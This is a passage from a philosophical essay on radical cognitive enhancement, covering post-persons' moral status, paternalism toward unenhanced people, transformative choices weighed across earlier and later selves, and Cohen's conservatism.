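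McMahan's *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement* (2009) shows how far this conflicts with common beliefs. Most people think it is permissible to kill a chimpanzee if its organs could save a human life. Nobody in our society would suggest killing a human being with similar capacities for their organs, even to save several people. McMahan thinks nobody has yet reconciled these two beliefs.

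The philosopher Rahul Kumar answers that what we owe an individual depends on the characteristic life of its species, and that a human life normally includes rational self-government. McMahan asks in reply why the nature of some individuals should determine how to treat others who lack it. He has a point, but Kumar's answer would protect Ruth, and people with severe cognitive disabilities, without testing anyone's abilities. It would leave the status of a radically enhanced person uncertain, since such a person might no longer belong to the species.

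The equality problem is to explain why everyone above the threshold should have the same status when some are much further above it than others. Christiano (2014) applies this problem to differences in rationality and ends with a dilemma. Either these differences make people's status somewhat unequal, though they remain equal in some respect, or differences above a certain threshold are like differences in natural talent, which don't affect status but do call for some redistribution. On the second option, Hanna's sharper mind would not give her higher status than Ruth, and Ruth would have a claim to some of what Hanna gains from it.

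### People as a post-person might see them

David DeGrazia, another philosopher, tried to give the description Buchanan had asked for. He imagines the year 2145, when a large group of genetically modified people typically speak ten to twelve languages. They can easily detect how their upbringing and biology push them towards particular beliefs. They are impartial whenever morality requires it, and they judge as well under stress as at leisure. They so rarely act against their better judgement that they regard anyone who does as having a psychological disorder.

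DeGrazia isn't sure whether the enhanced people of 2145 would have a higher moral status than ours. He claims only that they would have about as much reason to think so as humans have to think themselves above animals. A defender of a threshold for full moral status will say that ordinary people can answer for their conduct and dogs can't. DeGrazia replies that a trained dog is slightly accountable, since its owner can expect it to come when called and not to bite friends of the family. He thinks a large enough difference in degree amounts to a difference in kind. If people rank above dogs because they are so much more accountable, enhanced people could rank themselves above us on the same grounds.

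Buchanan denies that even the cleverest dog is accountable in the relevant sense. If a being can respond to reasons, others must reason with it instead of manipulating it, and may hold it responsible for what it does. He can't see how even a much greater capacity to respond to reasons could change how a being should be treated as much as having the capacity at all does. He grants that the enhanced people DeGrazia imagines would be more admirable than we are, but asks where the threshold for higher status lies. Without one, every small difference in accountability would create a difference in status, even among people alive now.

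Buchanan seems right about the example, because the people of 2145 are just much better at things that humans already do. His demand for an exact line is less persuasive, because adults are clearly accountable even though nobody can say exactly when a child becomes accountable.

DeGrazia tentatively favours the view that all beings capable of feeling have moral status, that this status has no levels, and that differences in their interests justify differences in treatment. He applies this to a sinking lifeboat with four people and a dog, in which all will drown unless one goes overboard. The people may throw out the dog because it would lose less by dying than any of them would, and this explanation doesn't depend on the dog having a lower status.

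Even if moral status has no ranks, enhanced people could be owed more than unenhanced people. Douglas, in a commentary on DeGrazia, pointed out that greatly enhanced people would probably have more interests than we do, and stronger ones, which would give them stronger claims. Douglas also warned against choosing a theory of moral status because it keeps us at the top. It might be bad for us if enhanced people outranked us, but that isn't evidence that they wouldn't.

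### Agar's case against creating post-persons

Agar accepts that all existing persons are equals but thinks this supports less than Buchanan claims. He uses Douglas's distinction between strong and weak thresholds. No improvement in ability can raise a person's moral status above a strong threshold, while above a weak one moderate improvements make no difference but larger ones might. Agar compares weak thresholds to a Spanish school that sorts students into introductory, intermediate and advanced classes. Students in the intermediate class vary a good deal in ability. Existing people could likewise differ in ability and share the same moral status, even if a higher status is possible.

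He also explains why nobody can describe a higher class. If a form of reasoning defines the class, then anyone who really understood that reasoning could do it, at least haltingly, and would already belong to the class. He compares this with understanding Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which means being able to work through the main steps of the proof with pencil and paper, not just recite the conclusion. So we should expect to be unable to describe a higher status whether or not one exists.

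Agar argues by induction for a moral status higher than that of persons. He counts three levels so far, those of rocks (zero), animals that can feel, and persons. He sees no upper limit to practical reasoning, just as there is none to mathematics. A person could in principle know everything there is to know about English, because its speakers have only a finite amount of knowledge between them, but there is always more mathematics. Since the small range of minds we know includes three levels, he thinks the unlimited range above us probably contains at least one more. He would defer on such matters to sincere beings of greater intelligence, as a moderately good mathematics student defers to a better one.

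Three cases are few to generalise from, and one of them is having no status at all. The two steps between them also came with new capacities, first feeling and then accountability. Extending the pattern to a higher status therefore requires another new capacity, and more of the old ones may not be enough. Schwitzgebel thinks such a capacity may be possible, and that we might understand it no better than a sea turtle understands cryptocurrency. If moral status has several sources, he sees no clear reason to assume that human beings have all of them. But someone who thinks it has a single source, such as practical reasoning, need not accept this. *Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer* also says it is unclear why post-persons would get the boost in status that an animal would get from becoming a person.

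Deference is also riskier here than in mathematics. A student who can't follow a proof can usually see that its results work. Ruth would have only the post-persons' word that their moral claims were stronger, and they would stand to gain from that answer. Agar relies on their sincerity, but many people have sincerely and wrongly believed themselves superior.

Agar thinks it would be wrong to create post-persons, if they are possible. He makes the assumption least favorable to his view, that post-persons would never mistreat anyone and would give unenhanced people exactly what morality requires. Even so, he expects that they could rightly impose great sacrifices on unenhanced people.

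Agar begins with inviolability, the protection persons have against being sacrificed for some greater good. He reports McMahan's argument that this protection comes in degrees. In "supreme emergencies", a sacrifice prevents an enormous harm. For example, it may be permissible to sacrifice a few workers at a nuclear power plant to stop a reactor from destroying a town. If post-persons had greater inviolability than persons, many more human lives might have to be at stake to justify sacrificing a post-person than to justify sacrificing a person.

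Supreme emergencies are rare, so Agar worries more about what he calls "supreme opportunities", in which a sacrifice would bring a great benefit. People don't allow lethal medical experiments on other people, however useful the results, but they do allow them on monkeys. Post-persons with diseases of their own might see unenhanced humans, their nearest relatives, as the ideal subjects.

The argument depends on why it is wrong now to experiment on people in this way. If it is wrong because people can reason and answer for themselves, Ruth keeps her protection whatever happens to anyone else. But if it is wrong because nobody involved has a higher status, she loses that protection when post-persons arrive. Agar prefers the second explanation because it fits how people treat beings below them, such as when they feed carrots to rabbits and test treatments on rhesus monkeys. This is weak evidence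 for anyone who, like McMahan, thinks much of our treatment of animals is indefensible.

Agar also doubts that unenhanced people would get much in return. Monkeys have been used in research on Parkinson's disease, but no hospital would put a monkey ahead of a human patient for the resulting therapy. Likewise, post-persons would probably meet all their own needs first. He concludes that, since nobody has a duty to create beings with such demanding needs, we should avoid any degree of cognitive enhancement that risks producing them.

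Robert Sparrow is largely sympathetic to Agar. In *The perils of post-persons*, he argues that post-persons are easier to conceive of, and a greater threat, than Agar suggests.

In *The moral status of post-persons*, Hauskeller (2013) rejects both halves of Agar's argument. He sees too little reason to expect that radically enhanced people would have a higher moral status, and he denies that creating them would be wrong even if they did. He regards talk of moral status mostly as shorthand for differences in capacity that seem morally relevant. A rock has no moral status because it can't feel or think, so nothing can hurt it. If Hauskeller is right, counting the existing levels of status is the wrong way to predict a new one. Anyone who wanted to experiment on Ruth would have to name a capacity of post-persons that made this permissible, and their better reasoning doesn't reduce her suffering.

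### Whether the loss could be justified

The second premise also faces a simple objection. In the National Humanities Center's *Enhancing Moral Status?*, the philosopher Ron Sandler bases moral status on an individual's own capacities and relationships. If Ruth keeps hers, she keeps her moral status, however much other people are enhanced.

A commenter on Sandler's essay was still worried and imagined most chickens becoming as capable as chimpanzees. The remaining chickens would keep the same status, but they would now have lower priority when food ran short. Sandler accepts this and sees nothing wrong with it in itself. Population growth also reduces each person's fair share of a fixed supply, and adding people isn't wrong for that reason alone. He does object to intentionally creating a situation in which some must be sacrificed for others.

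Douglas thinks Buchanan's doubts about the two premises fail, and offers a different reply. He argues that even if enhancement would leave unenhanced people less immune to permissible harm, it need not worsen the distribution of that immunity across all beings, because the people who became post-persons would gain some immunity.

Suppose it now takes a threat to 1,000 lives to justify killing any one person. After enhancement, it takes a threat to a million people to justify killing a post-person, but a threat to only 100 post-persons to justify killing Ruth, who is unenhanced. The total protection across everyone may be greater than before. Whether the new distribution is as good as the old one depends on how much extra weight to give to those with the least protection, and Ruth is now one of them. She could accept that the world as a whole was no worse and still reasonably wish that nobody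 had changed it.

Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, replies to Agar that the comparison with monkeys is mismatched. Monkeys are probably worse off because people exist, but people often mistreat monkeys, whereas Agar assumes that post-persons would never mistreat anyone. The right comparison is with a world in which people treated animals only as morality allows. If morality requires generous compensation for harm, animals might be no worse off in that world than in one without people.

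Douglas adds that even uncompensated harm might be justified. He imagines a world with all of today's animals but no people, and a godlike observer who could add people to it. Adding them would make the animals' lives worse, but many of the people would have rich and fulfilling lives. Douglas finds it far from clear that the observer should refuse, and post-persons might have lives richer than any human life.

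He also thinks that people who became post-persons would benefit, as long as they remained the same individuals. McMahan's work gives a reason to discount that benefit. He argues that the strength of someone's present interest in a future good depends partly on how closely their present mind is connected to the mind that will enjoy it. He uses this to explain why there is little reason to give an animal a human mind for the animal's own sake. Similarly, the further an enhancement took Hanna from her present self, the weaker her present interest in its benefits would be.

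Buchanan is more optimistic about the prospect. If post-persons were morally better than we are, they wouldn't exploit us, and they would presumably understand how much people value running their own lives. They might also solve many of our problems. We could then be better off overall despite no longer having the highest moral status, and if we did lose something, it might only be privileges we no longer deserved. But moral improvement might not keep pace with other enhancements, and Buchanan cautions that people would have to avoid a transitional stage in which enhanced beings were powerful but not yet good enough to be safe.

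### One drug and six patients

Suppose a hospital has one dose of a drug that can save either one post-person or, if divided, five unenhanced people. The post-person has 1,000 good years ahead, and each of the others has 40.

| View of moral claims | What the hospital compares | Who gets the drug |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold, and numbers count | Five equal lives against one | The five |
| One threshold, and numbers don't count | No totals | A coin toss decides |
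| No ranks, but larger interests count for more | 200 years of life against 1,000 | The post-person |
| Higher status, with a post-person counting as ten people | Five against ten | The post-person |

The case adapts one from the philosopher John Taurek's *Should the Numbers Count*, in which a drug can save either one person or five others. Taurek questions the assumption that the five deaths would be worse than the one. If all six were strangers, he would toss a coin to give each an equal chance, but he might give the whole drug to the one person if he knew and liked that person. An unenhanced doctor might similarly favour Ruth out of partiality towards other unenhanced people, but that wouldn't show that Ruth had the stronger claim.

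With these numbers, DeGrazia's view is worse for unenhanced people than the view that ranks them lower. Eleven of them would outweigh a post-person who counts as ten people, but it would take 26 to outweigh 1,000 years of life. So to protect Ruth, we would need to limit how far larger interests can outweigh smaller ones, as well as abolish levels of status.

People already disagree about whether to save whoever has more to lose. McMahan describes a runaway train that someone can divert onto either of two tracks, one with a 20-year-old on it and the other with a 90-year-old. Some liberals would spare the 20-year-old for that reason, and others would choose at random out of respect for equality. Those who would spare the 20-year-old need to explain why they wouldn't also save a post-person who has more to lose than Ruth, an unenhanced patient. They could appeal to the years each patient has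 already had. If the post-person is 300 and Ruth is 45, a prioritarian has a reason to favour Ruth, since another year matters more for someone who has had fewer.

Saving the post-person would not, however, show that others may use Ruth for the post-person's benefit. Suppose the hospital could make the drug only by killing her. A doctor who thinks a scarce medicine should go to the patient with larger interests can still refuse, on the grounds that nobody may kill an innocent person to treat someone else. Agar expects post-persons to override this protection, but a rescue case can't show whether they could.

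The case also assumes that the hospital can count its patients. Schwitzgebel doubts that this would always be possible with future AI persons, which might copy themselves, divide and merge. If one being could split into a hundred and later recombine, it might have no definite number of claims to the drug, even if each person counts equally.

### Taking decisions away from people of normal ability

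*Enhancement and Civic Virtue* cites Daniel Wikler alongside Fukuyama, but Wikler's argument doesn't depend on enhanced and unenhanced people differing in moral status. In 2009 he asked whether civil liberties depend on people having roughly equal mental ability. To protect people who can't manage some decisions, such as how to invest savings or whether to accept medical treatment, societies now let courts and guardians decide for them. If most people became much more intelligent, people of present-day normal ability might look equally unfit to manage their affairs, and the enhanced majority could claim the same right to decide for them.

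A guardian can make decisions for someone without thinking that person matters less. Parents do this for young children whose lives they value above their own. So even if Buchanan is right about the threshold for moral status, Hanna could respect Ruth as an equal and still propose to take over her bank account.

The usual answer is that competence is also a threshold, set by the task. To consent to an operation, Ruth has to understand what the surgeon will do, what could go wrong and what will probably happen if she refuses, and weigh this against what she cares about. She can do that now, and she could still do it if Hanna learned to do it in a second. If a gap in ability justified taking over, today's most brilliant people would already have the right to manage everyone else's lives. Financial advisers usually understand investments better than their clients, but that doesn't entitle them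 to overrule a client who wants to spend the money on a boat.

This answer protects Ruth only while the tasks stay the same. Wikler contrasts life on a farm with life in a big city, where intelligence is a greater advantage. Suppose choosing a pension takes an ability of 60 on some scale, and Ruth has 100. Enhanced bankers then design pensions for enhanced customers, and choosing one sensibly takes 150. Ruth is now incompetent to choose one, much as she couldn't find specimens once the labels had gone. Wikler asks whether people of normal ability would have any right to a society simple enough for them, and it isn't obvious that they would.

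Ruth could also become unable to take part in politics, for reasons unrelated to anyone's own good. *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* notes that most adults think it is permissible to run political institutions that some cognitively disabled adults can't understand and that legally exclude children. Enhanced people might think the same about institutions that Ruth can't understand.

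Liberals have a stronger reply about private decisions than about shared institutions. Classical liberalism allows paternalism only towards people who can't form and pursue their own aims, and Ruth can. Hanna may know much more than Ruth about pensions without knowing whether Ruth would rather retire early or leave money to her niece. She is perhaps less likely to know this than before, since her interests are now so different from Ruth's. When a decision is too complicated, Hanna can explain the options or offer a simpler pension, and leave Ruth to choose.

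Many adults with intellectual disabilities already vote, marry and hold jobs with support. If people of normal ability would want an enhanced majority to try supporting them before taking away their decisions, they have the same reason to try supporting the people whose decisions they restrict now.

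## Whose values should judge a change that alters values

When Hanna helps Ruth choose a pension, she can leave the aims to Ruth and advise only on how to reach them. She can't do that if Ruth asks whether to take the implant, because the implant would change Ruth's aims. Hanna is glad she had her own operation, and by her present values she is right. But she might well have refused it if she had known that odd specimens and long walks would come to bore her, and that would have been the right choice by the values she held then.

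Neither Hanna nor Ruth can settle the matter alone. Hanna has lived both ways, but she can no longer enjoy the walks she remembers. If she calls them a waste of time, she is describing how they look to someone who no longer cares about what they offered. Ruth still cares, but she has lived only one way and doesn't know what it is like to see patterns across a continent's flora.

The philosopher L. A. Paul made this difficulty prominent in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*. Blackford reports that she defines a transformative experience as one that gives people knowledge they can get only by going through it and changes the standards by which they judge it. Someone choosing such an experience has to decide for two selves with different preferences. Paul asks which should matter more, "Your preferences now, or your preferences after the experience?"

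The two parts of the definition raise separate problems. A good enough simulation might end Ruth's ignorance by letting her spend an afternoon with Hanna's memory, but she would still have to decide whether to judge that afternoon by her own standards or Hanna's.

### Being glad afterwards

The fact that you will later be glad you made a choice is not always a good reason to make it. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, gives the example of Deborah, who wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, she will have a different child without that risk. But if she doesn't wait, she will love the child she has and be glad she didn't have a different one instead. Few people would think this future gladness a good reason to conceive now.

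Cheragh is deciding whether to write a novel. Writing it would raise her literary standards so far that she would think the book a failure and wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards, know that the book would have met them, and wish she had written it. She will regret either choice, whereas Deborah's choice would produce the approval that seems to justify it.

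### The Russian who distrusted his later self

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, describes a man who tries to make his present values settle a later decision. A young Russian in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he changes his mind. If he loses his ideals, he tells her, "I want you to think that I cease to exist." In middle age, he asks her to let him revoke the document.

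People of sound mind can normally release others from promises made to them. Parfit compares this to a general who orders his troops to attack and to disregard any later order. If he then tells them to retreat, they should retreat. But Parfit thinks the Russian's wife could plausibly believe that she made her promise to the young man she married, who in a sense no longer exists, so his cynical later self can't release her from it.

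Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, turns this reasoning against the young man. If the two selves are so separate that the older one can't waive a promise made to the younger, the younger one had no right to sign away the older one's land. The wife is also about twenty years older, so she may not be the self who made the promise. The husband has lost his socialism but not all his memories, traits and projects, so he may keep some right to release her.

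Beck's objection seems right, and it applies to Hanna too. Suppose that before her operation she had signed an instruction to remove the implant if she ever stopped caring about odd specimens. A surgeon who obeyed it would be operating on a healthy, unwilling woman. Hanna's earlier self can't have that much authority but might have a weaker claim.

Pettigrew defends a claim of this kind. He imagines Roshni, whose late grandmother gave up many interests to educate her and wanted her to go to university. Roshni can reasonably let that wish count when she decides. He argues that people who have justly benefited from certain sacrifices their past selves made likewise owe those selves' values some weight. Hanna's earlier self spent fifteen years learning the plants that the implant now helps her recall. On Pettigrew's view, Hanna might owe it to that earlier self to keep the odd specimens in good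 order, even if they bore her now.

### Agar's argument from species

Agar gives present values much more authority. His view, which he calls species-relativism, is that members of one species can rightly value experiences and ways of living that have no value for members of another. The philosopher John Danaher reconstructs the resulting argument in Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Species-Relativist Argument* (2011):

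1. Human beings should do what promotes or honours their values, and should not do what fails to.
2. Experiences and ways of living that one species rightly values may have no value for another.
3. Radical enhancement may create beings who are not human.
4. So radical enhancement may create beings whose experiences and ways of living lack value for human beings.
5. So human beings should not pursue radical enhancement.

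Danaher supplied the first premise himself, because Agar leaves it unstated. The conclusion also doesn't follow from the fourth step alone, because that step is only about what may happen, and people do many worthwhile things that may turn out badly. Agar therefore adds the precautionary principle, which is roughly that people should avoid an activity with even a small chance of leading to a particularly bad outcome, unless its defenders can show that the outcome won't happen.

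Danaher doesn't object to using this principle but notes, following Neil Manson, that someone has to specify how bad the outcome must be, how strong the evidence for it must be, and what people should do about it. A strict enough version could also condemn staying unenhanced, for instance if only enhanced scientists could stop some future plague. Agar (2014) allows for such cases in *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, accepting having posthuman children if nothing else would prevent an apocalypse.

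Agar illustrates his view with *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, a film in which aliens replace humans with "pod people". As Davies describes them, pod people don't value emotions, want above all to convert everyone else, and are satisfied with what they have become. Agar thinks that being a pod person is not objectively bad, but that it would be a mistake for a human to become one, even if they knew they would be glad afterwards. In his letter, he finds "nothing objectively inferior" about being posthuman or being a chimpanzee, but says his own values make it unwise for him to become either.

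The film is a good argument against trusting later approval, since a pod person's contentment wouldn't reassure anybody. It is a worse model of enhancement. Hanna chose her implant and still loves botany, while the aliens don't ask permission and their victims stop caring about nearly everything they used to love.

Growing up also changes people's values, and hardly anyone thinks children should avoid it. Agar replies that children want and expect to grow up, which gives their future adult selves authority over them. Responsible parents won't let an eight-year-old marry or join the army, because the adult she becomes will be better informed and might reject the choice. Agar argues that adults who expect to undergo radical enhancement should likewise defer to their enhanced selves, but that adults who don't expect it can ignore an enhanced judge who finds their marriage or lifelong passion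 for Jane Austen worthless.

This gives Ruth a good answer to Hanna, but it doesn't help anyone who is still deciding. People who plan to enhance would judge by their enhanced selves' standards, and people who plan not to would judge by their present ones, so either group's standards will probably favour what it already plans to do.

### Whether the species matters

Danaher doubts that the boundary between species matters morally as much as Agar thinks, and Blackford doubts that radical enhancement would cross it. Agar relies on the common biological definition of a species as a group whose members can breed with each other but not with outsiders, and he expects radical enhancement to create barriers to reproduction between enhanced and unenhanced people. Blackford thinks these barriers would be mostly psychological, and perhaps no greater than those that already exist between cultures or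 classes. People who didn't age might marry mainly among themselves, much as rich people in Hollywood do, without becoming another species.

The idea of a shared set of human values is also shaky. Blackford grants that people everywhere have cared about their kin and their society's survival, and have felt some empathy for outsiders. Beyond this minimum, he finds that values vary greatly. If there are further universal values, they might include impatience with human limits.

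Davies thinks Agar's argument works better if it depends on how important a value is to the person who holds it, rather than on species. He imagines a young radical who worries that she will grow up to be a ruthless capitalist like her father. Ruthless capitalists are human, but she may still have reason to resist becoming one, or to make it harder for her later self to get what it wants. And becoming a pod person might not be so bad for someone who was deeply troubled by their emotions and wanted to be rid of them.

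This version is more convincing, but it supports a weaker conclusion. Ruth has a good reason to refuse an implant that would end her love of odd specimens, while a colleague who has always found them tedious lacks that reason, and neither woman can cite human nature against the other. Davies draws on G. A. Cohen's view that people have some reason to keep valuable things even when they could replace them with better ones, but adds that a large enough benefit can outweigh this kind of reason. Agar objects only to radical enhancements, whose benefits would be the largest and so the most likely to outweigh his objection.

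### Present values that allow for change

The dispute between earlier and later selves would be easy to settle if some values had authority over everyone, whatever they wanted. Ted Chu, whose manifesto Blackford discusses, thinks humanity's purpose is to create cosmic beings that will carry evolution forward. Blackford asks why anybody who doesn't already care about this should adopt that purpose, and he doubts that the idea of such authority is even coherent.

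Blackford concludes that people have to choose by the values they have now, but these values needn't oppose change. People who become parents or train as doctors know that their priorities will shift, and many welcome this. Only people who valued keeping their values unchanged would have to refuse such a change, and he doubts that everyone holds that value. Hanna may have wanted to understand more plants and been willing to let her interests change as a result. If so, she and Ruth both chose reasonably by the values they had at the time.

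Openness to change is easier when people know roughly what to expect, as medical students do because they have met doctors. Blackford borrows the philosopher Agnes Callard's contrast between aspiring to a role and going on an open-ended adventure, such as a young American's trip to Europe to find herself. The first people to enhance themselves radically would be on an adventure, with nobody to learn from. Blackford therefore recommends moving through moderate enhancements, pausing to take stock, and limiting how bad the worst outcome could be, judged by present standards.

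When people review a series of changes in themselves, each step may already have changed the standards they judge by. Davies describes a young couple, deeply in love, who go into politics. Over the years their marriage becomes a convenient display for voters, and they come to see their early love as naive. The change was gradual and they regret nothing, but Davies thinks they would have had strong reasons to resist it if they had foreseen it. The same could happen to someone whose AI adviser slowly shifted what they cared about.

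Agar similarly argues that dementia is worth preventing however slowly it develops. The comparison shows that slowness isn't enough to make a change acceptable. It doesn't show that gradual enhancement would be a loss, because dementia is a loss by almost anyone's standards. A review would be more useful if it included people who hadn't taken the latest step, or at least a record of what the first participants had wanted to keep.

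A series of enhancements may also never produce a final judge, because each new self could overrule the one before. Davies compares this to an infinitely long beach that gets slightly better the farther you walk. Anyone who keeps walking will never sit down and enjoy it. But most people could stop at a good spot, knowing the choice was somewhat arbitrary. Davies thinks people who value stability could stop enhancing themselves in the same way.

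### Weighing earlier and later selves

Pettigrew treats a person as a group made up of past, present and future selves, and judges an outcome by a weighted average of how much each self values it. For beliefs about what will happen, he uses only the present self's, which should already take account of the evidence that earlier selves had. When an option could turn out in several ways, he multiplies the average value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results.

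Suppose Ruth rates staying as she is at 10 and taking the implant at 4. If she took it, she would come to rate staying as she was at 2 and taking the implant at 9. Let w be the weight given to her present ratings and 1 − w the weight given to her later ones.

| | Staying | Changing |
|---|---|---|
| Present self, weight w | 10 | 4 |
| Later self, weight 1 − w | 2 | 9 |
| Weighted average | 2 + 8w | 9 − 5w |

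Staying scores higher than changing if 2 + 8w > 9 − 5w, which requires w to be greater than 7/13, or about 0.54. With equal weights (w = 0.5), changing scores higher, 6.5 to 6.

McMahan's point about weak connections to a future mind is also relevant to the weights. Parfit similarly argues that people can rationally care less about a future self to whom they are less closely connected, so Ruth could give her present self more weight. But Parfit also compares future selves to future generations, who "have no vote" and need protection. Ruth may discount her later self's opinions, but this doesn't entitle her to make that self miserable.

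The table includes the changed Ruth's rating of staying, although she will never exist if Ruth stays. Pettigrew instead counts only the selves who would exist in each outcome. If Ruth stays and her values don't otherwise change, all of those selves rate staying at 10, so it scores 10. Changing still scores 9 − 5w, which can never be more than 9, so staying now scores higher at every weight.

The weights still matter in Pettigrew's own example. Aneri is choosing between working as a conservation officer, which she rates at 5, and joining the police, which she rates at 3. Joining the police would make her value conformity more, and she would then rate police work at 10 and conservation at 1. Pettigrew ignores her past selves for simplicity and concludes that she should join if her present self's weight is below 5/7, or about 0.71. If the future police officer's low rating of conservation work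 also counted, the limit would rise to 9/11, or about 0.82, which would make joining easier to justify.

Pettigrew's rule leaves out selves who will never exist. This makes some sense, because if Ruth declines the implant, there will be no enhanced Ruth to regret that choice. But suppose someone brought up to expect very little rates her narrow life at 10, and would rate it at 2 if she were educated. Her educated self's opinion seems relevant even if she never gets the education, but the rule would ignore it when scoring the life she has now.

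Both calculations assume that a 9 from the later Ruth means as much as a 9 from the present one. Gambles can measure value within a single self. If Ruth is indifferent between getting something for certain and taking a gamble with a 70% chance of her best outcome and a 30% chance of her worst, it lies 70% of the way up her scale. But this method leaves the scale's zero and unit arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Doubling the later Ruth's ratings to 4 and 18 would raise the threshold in the table from 7/13 to 0.7.

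Adding 3 to her ratings, to make them 5 and 12, would not change that threshold, because it helps both options equally. But it could reverse the result under Pettigrew's rule. Staying would still score 10, while changing would score 12 − 8w and win whenever w was below 1/4. So a rule that counts only the selves who will exist requires a more exact comparison between them.

One way to align the scales would be to set each self's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1. Pettigrew rejects this method because a man who kept imagining worse tortures would raise the value of his lemon ice cream. Enhancement could cause the opposite problem if the implant let Ruth imagine far better lives than she can now, because the method would then lower the value of everything she already enjoyed.

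Pettigrew instead asks people to compare differences. Aneri might judge, for instance, that the value she places on a police career has changed by as much as the difference, for her, between chocolate and vanilla ice cream. Two suitable comparisons would fix the whole scale. But Ruth can't make these comparisons reliably beforehand if Paul is right that people can't know what a transformed life will be like. Afterwards, she has to trust her memory of how much she used to care.

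### The reversal test

Ruth might rate staying as she is so highly only because she is used to it. In 2006, Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the reversal test to detect this bias. If people think that raising some trait would be bad, they should consider whether lowering it would be good. If they reject both changes, they need to explain why the present level is best, since it is unlikely to be best by chance. Ruth doesn't want a much better memory and presumably doesn't want a worse one, so she would need to explain why the memory she was born with is the best one to have.

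Bostrom and Ord also offer a "double" version of the test. Applied to memory, it imagines that a pollutant threatens to dull everyone's memory, so people take a permanent treatment that keeps it at its present level. Years later the pollutant disappears, and people's memory will become stronger than it was originally unless they deliberately weaken it. If nobody would want to weaken it, it is hard to explain why they should have opposed the same gain in the first place.

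The test works well against someone who thinks human memory is already ideal, but Ruth can object without thinking that. She doesn't want to lose her interests, and a large change in either direction might take them away. Parents who wouldn't swap their child for a cleverer or duller one aren't making a mistake about intelligence. The test is also designed for traits that people can have more or less of, and no obvious scale runs from loving odd specimens to loving continental patterns. Even where a scale exists, somebody has to decide which results would be better, and Ruth and Hanna would decide differently.

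### From one person to a society

Societies also make choices that change how their members later judge those choices. Blackford suggests that this can be fortunate, because if our ancestors had been better at predicting the future, they might have prevented changes that now seem good, such as the decline of many sexual taboos and of many old reasons for going to war. Most people today would agree that these changes were good, but the changes shaped the values they are using to judge.

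In a later article, Pettigrew discusses a similar problem with nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding any of them. One test of a nudge is whether the people it steered approve of it afterwards. Paul and Cass Sunstein worried that those people might approve only because the nudge had led to an experience that changed their values. A government that subsidised implants would face the same objection if it defended the policy by citing satisfied recipients.

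Unlike a person's earlier and later selves, enhanced and unenhanced people live at the same time and compete with each other. Ruth, for example, wants the curatorship that Hanna would get. So each has something to gain from how the change is judged, in addition to judging it by values the other doesn't share.

Counting everyone equally wouldn't make the verdict neutral. Suppose every unenhanced citizen rates the old way of running public institutions at 10 and a new way at 4, while every enhanced citizen rates the old way at 2 and the new way at 9. The arithmetic is the same as in Ruth's table, with w now standing for the unenhanced share of the population. The old way wins if that share is above about 54% and loses if it is below. Supporters of the new way can therefore win without persuading anyone that it is better, by getting more people to take the implant, and their opponents can win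 by keeping implants scarce.

Requiring a majority within each group would prevent this, but it would also let either group block any change, giving an advantage to whichever group preferred the existing arrangement. An expiry date could reduce that advantage if both groups agreed beforehand on what would happen when an arrangement lapsed.

It would help to begin with outcomes that both groups consider bad. Blackford thinks public debate can often appeal only to values that the participants hope they share. According to Philosophical Disquisitions, Agar accepts that different species might share some moral experiences, such as pain. Ruth and Hanna could therefore agree on a test before the herbarium drops its labels. They might restore the labels after a year if unenhanced staff could no longer do their jobs, or if keeping the labels would cost less than expected. Both would check the results.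 Hanna couldn't then dismiss the harm to Ruth just because her own interests had changed, and Ruth couldn't object merely because the place felt strange.

Such a test would work best for changes that people can undo, and it would depend on enhanced people explaining their reasons in terms that others could follow. They might see little point in doing so. But if Sparrow is right about how quickly enhancements go out of date, Hanna has her own reason to support the test, because in ten years people with newer implants may think her values as limited as she now thinks Ruth's.

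## Whether it matters that unenhanced humans continue

Suppose Ruth has every protection she could want. She and the other unenhanced people live long, comfortable lives, with work they enjoy and a full say in public affairs. The next generation of parents all freely choose enhancement for their children, with good results. A century later, the last unenhanced person dies in her sleep at ninety-six. It isn't obvious whether the world has lost anything.

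It is hard to find anyone the change has harmed. The unenhanced people had good lives, and their enhanced children are glad of what their parents chose. The unenhanced people who might have lived in the following century never exist, so nobody has deprived them of anything. The last few unenhanced people might be lonely, as the last speakers of a language can be, and Ruth might be sad that nobody like her will follow. Those are reasons to give them company and comfort, but the reasons end when these people die.

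Anyone who still sees a loss must mind losing either unenhanced humans as a kind or their practices, such as Ruth's patient attention to a single plant. Some arguments that seem to support preserving the kind support only preserving its practices, or only protecting the people who are alive now.

### Cohen's case for keeping what exists

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends the bias towards existing valuable things that Davies drew on. Cohen thinks people can value a thing as the particular valuable thing it is (its particular value) or because of its relation to them (its personal value), as well as for the value it contains. He opposes the view that only the value a thing contains matters, which implies that people should exchange anything they have for something better.

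*Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) illustrates particular value with Michelangelo's *David*. Suppose Michelangelo had carved it from a unique material and could make an even more beautiful statue of Eve, but only by destroying *David* and reusing the material. On Cohen's view, people should keep *David* even though everyone agrees that *Eve* would be better. The paper's example of personal value is a bride who keeps her wedding dress although she could buy a finer one. Her history with the dress gives her a reason to keep it that a stranger would not have.

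Cohen thought both kinds of value gave reasons to preserve human beings as they are, because human beings have a certain form of value and, in his words, "they are us". When he considered a genetic change that would eliminate envy, he decided that he wouldn't want us to lose all our bad features, partly because they help make human beings the particular creatures we cherish. He also imagined a man gradually replacing defective parts of his body, including parts of his brain, with perfect artificial substitutes, and called this "a ghastly scenario".

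Particular value belongs to things that exist, and Pugh and colleagues point out that in this case those things are many individual people rather than an abstract "humanity". Valuing *David* doesn't give anyone a reason to carve more statues. Likewise, valuing Ruth as she is would be a reason not to force an implant on her, but not a reason for anyone to have an unenhanced child after she dies.

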